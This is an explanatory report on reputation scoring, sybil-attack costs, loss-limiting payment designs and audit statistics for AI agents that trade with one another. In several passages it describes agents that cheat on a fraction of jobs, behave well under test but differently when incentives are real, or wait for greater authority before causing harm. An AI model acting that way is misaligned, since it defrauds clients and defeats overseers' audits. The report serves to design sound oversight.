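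The widths of all these pipes add up to what the attacker has paid outside providers. All water reaching the fake provider must pass through them, so the maximum flow can't exceed that total. The amplified rule widens only the pipes that leave the buyer, so the same limit holds. It also holds under the summation rule, because each fake customer adds at most what it has paid to the buyer's known providers. An attacker that pays outside providers $100 therefore gets a score of at most 100, however many wallets it uses.

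The attacker can lose less than $100, because it receives services for the money. A company that already buys a lot from popular providers could use those purchases to promote a provider of its own. If the attacker owns one of the buyer's known providers, it gets its payments to that provider back and loses only the fees.

### Usefulness and attack cost

Ramji and colleagues measure both how useful a score is and how much it would cost to attack, because a score that gave every provider the same number would be impossible to manipulate but useless. They compute scores from 90 days of payments ending on 21 June 2026. To test usefulness, they check whether the provider that a scoring rule ranks first for a buyer is the new provider that the buyer pays next, within 30 days. Buyers have 381 candidates on average, so a random choice would be right about 0.3% of the time. To measure the attack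 cost, they add a fake provider to the data and calculate the least an attacker would have to spend to get it ranked first for all 813 buyers in the test.

| Rule | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of payments received | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Money spent by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
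| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summation | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified rule predicts about as well as counting shared customers (the gap is 0.4 percentage points, or about three buyers), but it costs 23 times as much to defeat. Counting shared customers is cheap to defeat because a customer who has spent a cent counts as much as one who has spent $1,000. A top-25 place costs the most under the maximum-flow rule, but that rule produces ties for 78% of buyers and rarely picks the right provider.

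The $217,539 figure is misleading. Ramji and colleagues define the rule in the first row as a count of distinct customers, but that amount would cover the fees for 12.8 million transactions, and the data for those 90 days contain only 136,646 buyers. The test must therefore have counted payments. Overtaking the leader in distinct customers would cost at most about $2,300 in fees.

Weighting each relationship by the number of days with a payment, instead of by dollars, raises the amplified rule's success rate to 25.5%. An attacker could fake the payment history for little more than fees, but would have to wait one day for each day of it. Ramji and colleagues don't assign a dollar value to the waiting, so they can't compare this version's attack cost with the others'.

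The $8,259 is only about $10 per buyer, because a payment to a popular provider can raise the attacker's score with every buyer who uses that provider. Capturing only the largest buyer costs $291, about what that buyer spends in two days, based on its spending of $12,612 over 90 days. Lifting a typical agent's average rating on Base's ERC-8004 registry costs far less, about a quarter of a cent, but $291 still wouldn't deter an attacker that expects to win much of this buyer's business.

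These costs also include a fee of 1.7 cents per payment. The fee counts towards the score, so a typical one-cent payment adds 2.7 cents. Payment processors have often covered such fees themselves, although the largest one on Base began charging for payments in January 2026. Where a processor still covers the fee, an attacker gets credit for money it hasn't spent. Leaving fees out of the score would avoid this and lower the amplified rule's success rate only to 22.5%, but Ramji and colleagues give no attack costs for that version.

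### What payment records miss

Predicting a buyer's next purchase shows which providers are popular, not which ones behave well. A provider that takes $50 and delivers nothing has the same payment record as one that delivers, at least until customers stop coming back. The cheated customer's $50 also raises the provider's score with other buyers. Repeat purchases might reveal satisfaction, but 51% of the buyer-provider pairs in the data had only one payment, so it is common for a customer not to return.

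The proof leaves out the same kind of misconduct, because it assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker. Ramji and colleagues reason that such a payment would reflect real service. But an agent that serves 95% of its customers well and cheats the rest receives payments from many honest buyers, which give it a score for free. The candidate with a score of 8 in the earlier example could be such an agent. The attack tests have the same gap, since the fake provider always starts without customers. Anduin therefore protects buyers against fake popularity, but not against an agent that builds up real business and then cheats on a large job.

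Some of the predictions may also be easy because one operator controls many of the wallets. If the operator moves them together from one of its services to another, a rule based on shared customers will predict the move well, whatever the quality of the services. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself but don't describe removing payments within linked groups of wallets. Ling and colleagues' figures come from one blockchain and a mostly earlier period, so they don't establish how many of the 813 buyers this affects.

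Those 813 buyers are also unusual, since only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers made any payment in the next 30 days, and only 813 of these tried a provider that was new to them and that at least two buyers had already used. A buyer with no history gets no scores, and Ramji and colleagues suggest that it start from a curated list. A new provider has no score until a shared customer pays it. A cheat therefore gains little from a fresh identity, but an honest newcomer has to wait just as long for a score.

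### Limiting losses instead of ranking providers

A platform can also use past trade to limit how much a buyer may lose. *Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) proposed this for sites such as eBay. The system links any two people who have traded successfully, and the link's capacity is the total value of their trades. Before each sale, the system checks whether the maximum flow between buyer and seller is at least the price. If not, the marketplace can block the sale or require escrow.

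Suppose an attacker has sold one $5 item honestly, and its fake accounts have recorded thousands of dollars of trade with one another. Every path from an honest buyer to any of these accounts crosses the $5 link from that sale, so no honest buyer can spend more than $5 with them without getting a warning.

Bazaar also puts the trust that supports a sale on hold until the buyer gives feedback, so an attacker can't reuse it to sell to twenty people before the first complaint arrives. Positive feedback releases the hold and adds a new link between the buyer and the seller. Neutral or missing feedback only releases the hold, and negative feedback permanently removes the held amount.

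Anduin's scores don't get used up, and its theorem limits each fake provider's score but not the number of fake providers that can reach that limit. Stannat and colleagues raised this problem with flow-based scores, and *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) also describes it. In Bazaar, by contrast, all of an attacker's identities share a single limit.

Post and colleagues tested Bazaar on 8.9 million feedback entries from eBay's British site, covering 90 days. Bazaar wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 4.7% of good purchases, depending on the type of goods. They calculated that it would have flagged £164,792 worth of purchases that ended in negative feedback, or 36% of the total value of such purchases.

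The two results cover different sets of sellers. The first includes only people with at least five trades. The second adds up the amount by which each seller's sales with negative feedback exceed their sales with positive feedback in value, so a seller whose only sale went badly counts as caught. Bazaar would have flagged that sale, but only because it flags every newcomer who has neither a deposit nor a friend to vouch for them. The error rate leaves out good sales by such newcomers.

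### When buyers don't notice the harm

Bazaar guarantees that a seller can't steal more than the value of their successful trades with honest people, provided that buyers notice and report theft. Suppose a seller has £1,000 of trust and cheats on sales of £100 each. If every victim complains, the trust runs out after ten sales. If only a fifth complain and the others leave no feedback, each theft removes £20 of trust on average, so the seller can steal about £5,000.

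The result is worse if the other victims notice nothing and leave positive feedback. Each adds £100 of trust, so the seller's trust grows by an average of £60 per theft. The limit then shrinks over time only if more than half of victims complain. That might happen when a parcel never arrives, but it is much less likely when an agent hides a flaw in its code.

### Bounded payments between AI agents

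*AgentValve*, from October 2026, adapts Bazaar's method to AI agents and has similar feedback rules. Bazaar needs a marketplace operator that sees every trade, whereas in AgentValve the client finds paths of trust to the provider, and a smart contract checks those paths, transfers the payment and puts the trust on hold.

Under AgentValve, the money that honest clients could lose to dishonest providers at any moment can't exceed the trust that honest agents have extended to those providers. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the possible loss stayed the same, while under two policies based on public ratings it grew in proportion to the number of fakes. Both results follow from how the researchers set up the comparison, so they mainly confirm that the software works as intended. The limit also doesn't cap total losses over time. AgentValve's designers acknowledge that when buyers fail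 to report a theft in time, the contract restores the trust and the provider can steal again.

Trust initially comes from a few accounts that the system's founders choose, and everyone else has to rely on them. A new provider can buy trust from these accounts for a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of trust it receives. A provider that pays $20 and then steals $20 gains nothing, as long as the victim complains.

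Dishonest buyers can also attack the system, because a false complaint destroys trust along the whole path of a payment, including trust between honest agents. The design limits this damage by restricting the length of paths. If paths have at most ten links, each dollar that dishonest buyers pay to honest agents can destroy at most $9 of trust between honest agents. The attack costs less if an honest agent refunds the payment. A buyer can also repeatedly withhold feedback, keeping trust on hold until the deadline each time. The designers leave this problem to future work.

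The system would also block many payments from honest clients. The researchers built a trust network from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, with 1,055 agents and 1,628 links. They tried 100 payments of up to about $12 between random pairs. In 44 cases, the network didn't contain enough trust for the payment by any route. Even with paths of up to ten links, the system allowed only half of the payments. In a simulated network with 8,192 agents and six links each, it allowed all of them, so the method may become practical if agents trade much more with one another.

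Processing the simplest payment on Ethereum costs $0.04 to $0.21, which is 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment in Ramji and colleagues' data. This cost would hardly matter for a $500 job. But the client would need paths that carry $500 of trust, and the median link in the Ethereum network carries about $12.

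## Error rates a score needs before overseers can use it

A payment limit can contain losses even when no one knows which agents are bad. Most other decisions depend on telling good agents from bad ones, and how accurate a score must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A client who hires the second-best of two translation agents loses little, but if a platform bans a good agent, the company behind it may fail.

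### Base rates and the cost of mistakes

Suppose a platform hosts 10,000 agents, 1% of them bad, and its score flags 95% of bad agents and 5% of good ones. The score then flags 95 of the 100 bad agents and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so only 16% of the flagged agents are bad. Catching every bad agent would raise that share only to 17%.

Reducing false positives helps much more. With the same true positive rate, half of the flagged agents would be bad if the false positive rate were about 1%, and 90% if it were about 0.1%. The base rate matters just as much. If 10% of agents were bad, about 68% of the agents flagged by the original score would be bad.

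Whether 16% is good enough depends on what the platform does next. Let *p* be the probability that an agent is bad, *W* the cost of acting against a good agent, and *M* the cost of leaving a bad one alone. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average, and not acting costs *pM*. By Bayes' theorem, acting is therefore cheaper when:

prior odds × likelihood ratio > *W* / *M*

The prior odds are the number of bad agents for each good one before anyone looks at the score, here 1/99. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a bad agent is to produce the evidence than a good one is. For a flag, it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, or 19 in this example. Multiplying the two gives 19/99, or about 0.19, for the left side, so the platform should act if missing a bad agent does more than about 5.2 times as much harm as acting against a good one.

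A likelihood ratio of 19 is an average over all flagged agents, and the evidence against some of them is much weaker. If good agents get bad signals 5% of the time and bad agents 7%, a bad agent is only 1.4 times as likely as a good one to get four bad signals in 50 outcomes, but 12 times as likely to get ten. A platform that has the full record should use each agent's own ratio.

### What each use can tolerate

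The table applies the rule to three actions, using invented costs. Stopping a bad agent saves its future clients $100,000. The last column assumes that the score still catches 95% of bad agents.

| Action | Cost if the agent is good | Likelihood ratio needed | Highest tolerable false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | $2,000 | 2 | 48% |
| Suspension while experts examine the agent | $10,000 | 10 | 10% |
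| Permanent exclusion | $400,000 | 396 | 0.24% |

A false positive rate of 5% is low enough for audits and suspensions but about 20 times too high for exclusion. If the platform excluded all 590 flagged agents, it would save clients $9.5 million but cost good agents $198 million in business.

Overseers can act on much weaker evidence when the action is reversible. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents maintain together, separates quarantine from punishment for this reason. Quarantine limits an agent's influence but doesn't count towards harsher sanctions, and an agent that merely malfunctioned can return to full participation after a repair. The protocol also counts violations over 50 rounds, so a short run of errors is unlikely to trigger a severe sanction, and it allows a wrong diagnosis to be corrected later. The paper argues only informally that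 these measures keep wrongful sanctions rare.

A score can also start an examination that decides whether to exclude the agent. Prost's proposed network for scientists sends an account to human examiners when a suspicious signal lowers its rank by at least ten percentile points. Prost assumes that the examiners clear an honest account 90% of the time. At that rate, they would wrongly confirm about 50 of the 495 good agents flagged in the example as bad. If they also recognised 90% of the flagged bad agents, they would confirm 86 of them, and 63% of all confirmed agents would be bad.

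With the costs in the table, this is still not enough, because exclusion makes sense only if there are at least four bad agents for each good one. An appeal to a second panel with the same accuracy would leave 77 bad agents and five good ones, but only if that panel makes different mistakes from the first. This is unlikely if both panels consist of similar language models.

An acceptable average can also hide a high error rate for one group. Prost warns that such signals are built to detect unusual but legitimate behaviour, and recommends tracking how often examiners investigate each type of behaviour. If a tenth of good agents do unusual work, and the score wrongly flags 23% of them and 3% of the other good agents, the overall false positive rate is 5%.

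Ranking candidates requires the least accuracy, because the client will hire someone anyway. A score with an AUC of 0.7 ranks the good agent higher in 70% of good-bad pairs. A client who uses it to choose between two random candidates lowers the chance of hiring a bad agent from 1% to 0.6%. The score is useful for ranking, even though it would be far too unreliable for excluding anyone.

### How much longer the records must be

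If good agents produce bad signals in 5% of outcomes and bad agents in 7%, a platform needs about 1,500 outcomes per agent to keep both its false positive rate and its rate of missed bad agents at 5%. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1%, while still missing 5% of bad agents, raises the requirement to about 3,000. For the two models from the cheating benchmark, with poor detection and some false complaints, the same change raises it from about 7,300 to 14,500.

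Cutting false positives fifty-fold therefore only doubles the amount of data needed. The larger problem is that few agents have close to 1,500 outcomes. On the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied, rated agents have an average of two to seven ratings each.

A platform with four ratings per agent could flag every agent that has at least one bad rating. If bad agents get bad ratings 7% of the time and good agents 5% of the time, this flags 25% of bad agents and 19% of good ones. If 1% of all agents are bad, then 1.4% of the flagged agents are bad, hardly better than picking at random. Even if bad agents got bad ratings 30% of the time, only 4% of the flagged agents would be bad. These figures assume that every rating is genuine. Longer records would help only if clients complain about harmful jobs more often than about harmless ones.

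### Choosing whom to audit

A score that is useless for excluding agents can still make audits much more productive. Suppose the platform with 10,000 agents has 50 honest outcomes for each, with bad-signal rates of 5% and 7%, and can run 500 audits. For now, assume auditors always recognise a bad agent.

| How the platform chooses 500 agents | Bad agents found, on average |
|---|---|
| At random from all agents | 5 |
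| At random from agents with four or more bad signals | 10 |
| Those with the most bad signals | 16 |
| The 400 with the most bad signals, plus 100 others at random | 15 |

A test that flags agents with four or more bad signals in their records flags 47% of bad agents and 24% of good ones. Using this weak test to choose audits nearly doubles the number of bad agents they find. But it flags 2,372 good agents and only 47 bad ones, so a platform that excluded every flagged agent would lose about 50 good agents for each bad one it removed.

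At $2,000 each, the audits cost $1 million. With the same invented costs as before, random audits would save clients only about $500,000. Auditing randomly chosen agents with four or more bad signals would roughly break even, and auditing the agents with the worst records would save about $1.6 million.

If the platform reserves 100 audits for random agents, it catches only about one fewer bad agent, and those audits provide information that the others can't. They can reveal bad agents whose clients never notice the harm, and they let the platform estimate the base rate, the detection rate and the false-complaint rate among agents with good scores. One round isn't enough, because 100 random audits have about a 37% chance of finding no bad agents.

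Random checks also provide ongoing evidence about agents that clients avoid. In one simulation by Chard and colleagues, some agents answered correctly at first and then always gave wrong answers. The system caught 95% of these agents before the simulation ended. But the flagged agents then got little work, so their bad ratings faded and clients began to use them again until they received new bad ratings. A registry could prevent this cycle by keeping an audit finding in force until the agent passes another audit.

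The audits have to be thorough. An agent that cheats on 4% of jobs will pass a perfect check of one randomly chosen job 96% of the time. Telling apart the two models from the cheating benchmark takes about 200 runs even with perfect observation, so a $2,000 audit would have to check each run for about $10. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may behave well in a test but differently when real incentives are at stake. Auditors should therefore recheck some of the agent's past jobs for real clients and also run new tests.

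### Authority over rare, severe harm

When a platform grants an agent more authority, the dangerous mistake is trusting a bad agent. Suppose 1% of agents cause a $10 million loss once in 10,000 jobs on average, and the others never do. Letting a good agent work unsupervised for its next 10,000 jobs saves $10,000 in monitoring. The platform should stop supervising an agent for that long only if the odds that the agent is good are at least 1,000 to 1, and before it looks at any records, those odds are 99 to 1.

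A safe agent is only 1.1 times as likely as a dangerous one to complete a thousand jobs without an incident, so such a record raises the odds that an agent is safe to 109 to 1. Reaching 1,000 to 1 takes about 23,000 clean jobs if the platform detects every incident, and about 116,000 if it detects a fifth of them. If a dangerous agent waits for greater authority before doing harm, the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many clean jobs it completes.

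Limiting the possible damage is far more effective here. If a spending limit reduces the largest loss from $10 million to $100,000, the required odds fall from 1,000:1 to 10:1. The prior odds of 99:1 exceed this, so the platform could let an agent with no record work unsupervised within the limit. *AgentValve* makes a similar point about ERC-8004: a reputation score doesn't limit how much money a client's software can put at risk when it acts on that score.

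### Grading evidence by its strength

A platform can also reduce errors by collecting better evidence. In AgentReputation, a framework proposed by Chishti and colleagues in May 2026, every completed check produces a record of the agent, the task, the method, the result and the time. The record also includes any later dispute or penalty and a grade for the strength of the check. Automated tests rank above static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it, and below a review by experts who try to break the agent's work.

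The framework's policy engine uses these records to allocate jobs, set access rights and determine how closely to check the next job. In the example of the $10 million smart contract, it counts only security work that experts have reviewed. Alpha has none, so the engine either rejects it or requires a large deposit. Beta has 30 such audits and needs only a standard deposit.

This seems reasonable for choosing between the two agents, but 30 audits are too few to justify trusting Beta alone with the contract. Beta succeeded on 85% of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 94% for its true success rate, so it may fail on as many as a third of audits.

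The framework ranks methods by strength but does not specify how much more an expert review should count than an automated test. Chishti and colleagues suggest studying how reliable each method remains under repeated use, especially when agents try to game it. Detection and false-complaint rates are one possible basis for this weighting. In the cheating example, distinguishing the two models takes about 7,300 client reports or 420 expert checks, so each expert check is worth about 17 client reports. A platform could calculate such weights from its random audits, but the weights would change with the type of work and as agents learned to deceive a particular check.

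The framework is only a concept so far, with no experiments. It also relies on honest verifiers, so Chishti and colleagues recommend assigning them at random and cross-checking high-stakes work.

### Deposits and population monitoring

A deposit can partly make up for a new agent's lack of a track record, but whether it penalises bad agents more than good ones still depends on the evidence used to confiscate it. If a platform confiscates $1,000 after each bad signal, agents with bad-signal rates of 5% and 7% lose an average of $50 and $70 per job, so the deposit mainly punishes honest work. If the platform instead waits for experts to confirm harm, agents with harm rates of 1% and 5% lose an average of $10 and $50 per job.

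Deposits are impractical for the largest losses. In the $10 million example, an agent with no record would have to deposit more than $9 million before the platform could let it work unsupervised, and few honest newcomers could afford that. A spending limit gives the same protection without tying up money, but it rules out large jobs.

Some problems are easier to detect across a population of agents than in any one of them. Suppose 300 agents run on the same model, and an update raises their bad-signal rate from 5% to 7%. Five outcomes per agent are too few to show much about any one agent, but the combined 1,500 are enough to detect the change in the group. The platform could then suspend the update or audit a few of the agents thoroughly.

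Reid and colleagues describe several other uses of population monitoring. Shared account details and similar behaviour can reveal groups of fake identities, and a map of which agents influence one another could show that a small group is gaining unusual power. A marketplace operator is well placed to collect such data, but open networks have no platform between the agents. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations could pool their observations, but the methods are at an early stage and it isn't clear who would run such a system. Even the group of 300 would be hard to identify on an open network, where nobody can verify which agents share a model.

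### Checks before action

Reid and colleagues advise companies with agents on open networks to limit which tools those agents can use, how fast they can act and how much they can spend, regardless of the other party's record. These limits work even if the score is wrong.

Official guidance from 2026 also emphasises controls on what agents can do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published with international partners in May, covers agents that organisations deploy themselves. ASD advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks and monitor them continuously. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the guidance also calls for human approval of actions "where the cost of error is high", such as deleting critical records. In July, ASD again recommended starting with low-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy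 and privileges.

Singapore takes a similar approach. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes limits on agents' autonomy and access, and checkpoints at which a person must approve an action. But IMDA, the agency behind the framework, acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. Reviewing a thousand actions at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours.

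Asking people for too many approvals can also make them review each one less carefully. *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US standards agency, compares this to an attack in which hackers send login requests until a tired user accepts one. People who constantly see requests from an agent may learn to click "allow" without reading them.

A score can help direct limited human attention. A company could require approval for every irreversible or very expensive action, whatever the agent's score, and use scores to decide which other actions to sample for review. Reid and colleagues recommend a written policy on which outside agents a company will deal with, for what stakes, after what checks, and when it will withdraw. A reputation score could be one input to each of these decisions.

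Overseers can use likelihood ratios to combine a weak score with other evidence. If 1% of agents are bad, and 60% of bad agents fail a certain test compared with 3% of good ones, an agent that fails has a 17% chance of being bad. If it also has a bad reputation score, which bad agents get twice as often as good ones, the chance rises to 29%. This holds only if the errors in the test and the score are independent. If the same language model produced both, the second result may add little.

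Combining evidence also requires knowing which agent it belongs to. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it, instead of letting it log in as its user. This would help an investigator find out who was responsible for an action. But NIST finds this harder for consumers' agents, because companies have little control over those agents' identities and may mistake them for people.

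*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a NIST project to demonstrate identities for AI agents inside companies. The project's first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources. Reputation scores would matter most for those agents, because a company can inspect and control its own agents directly.
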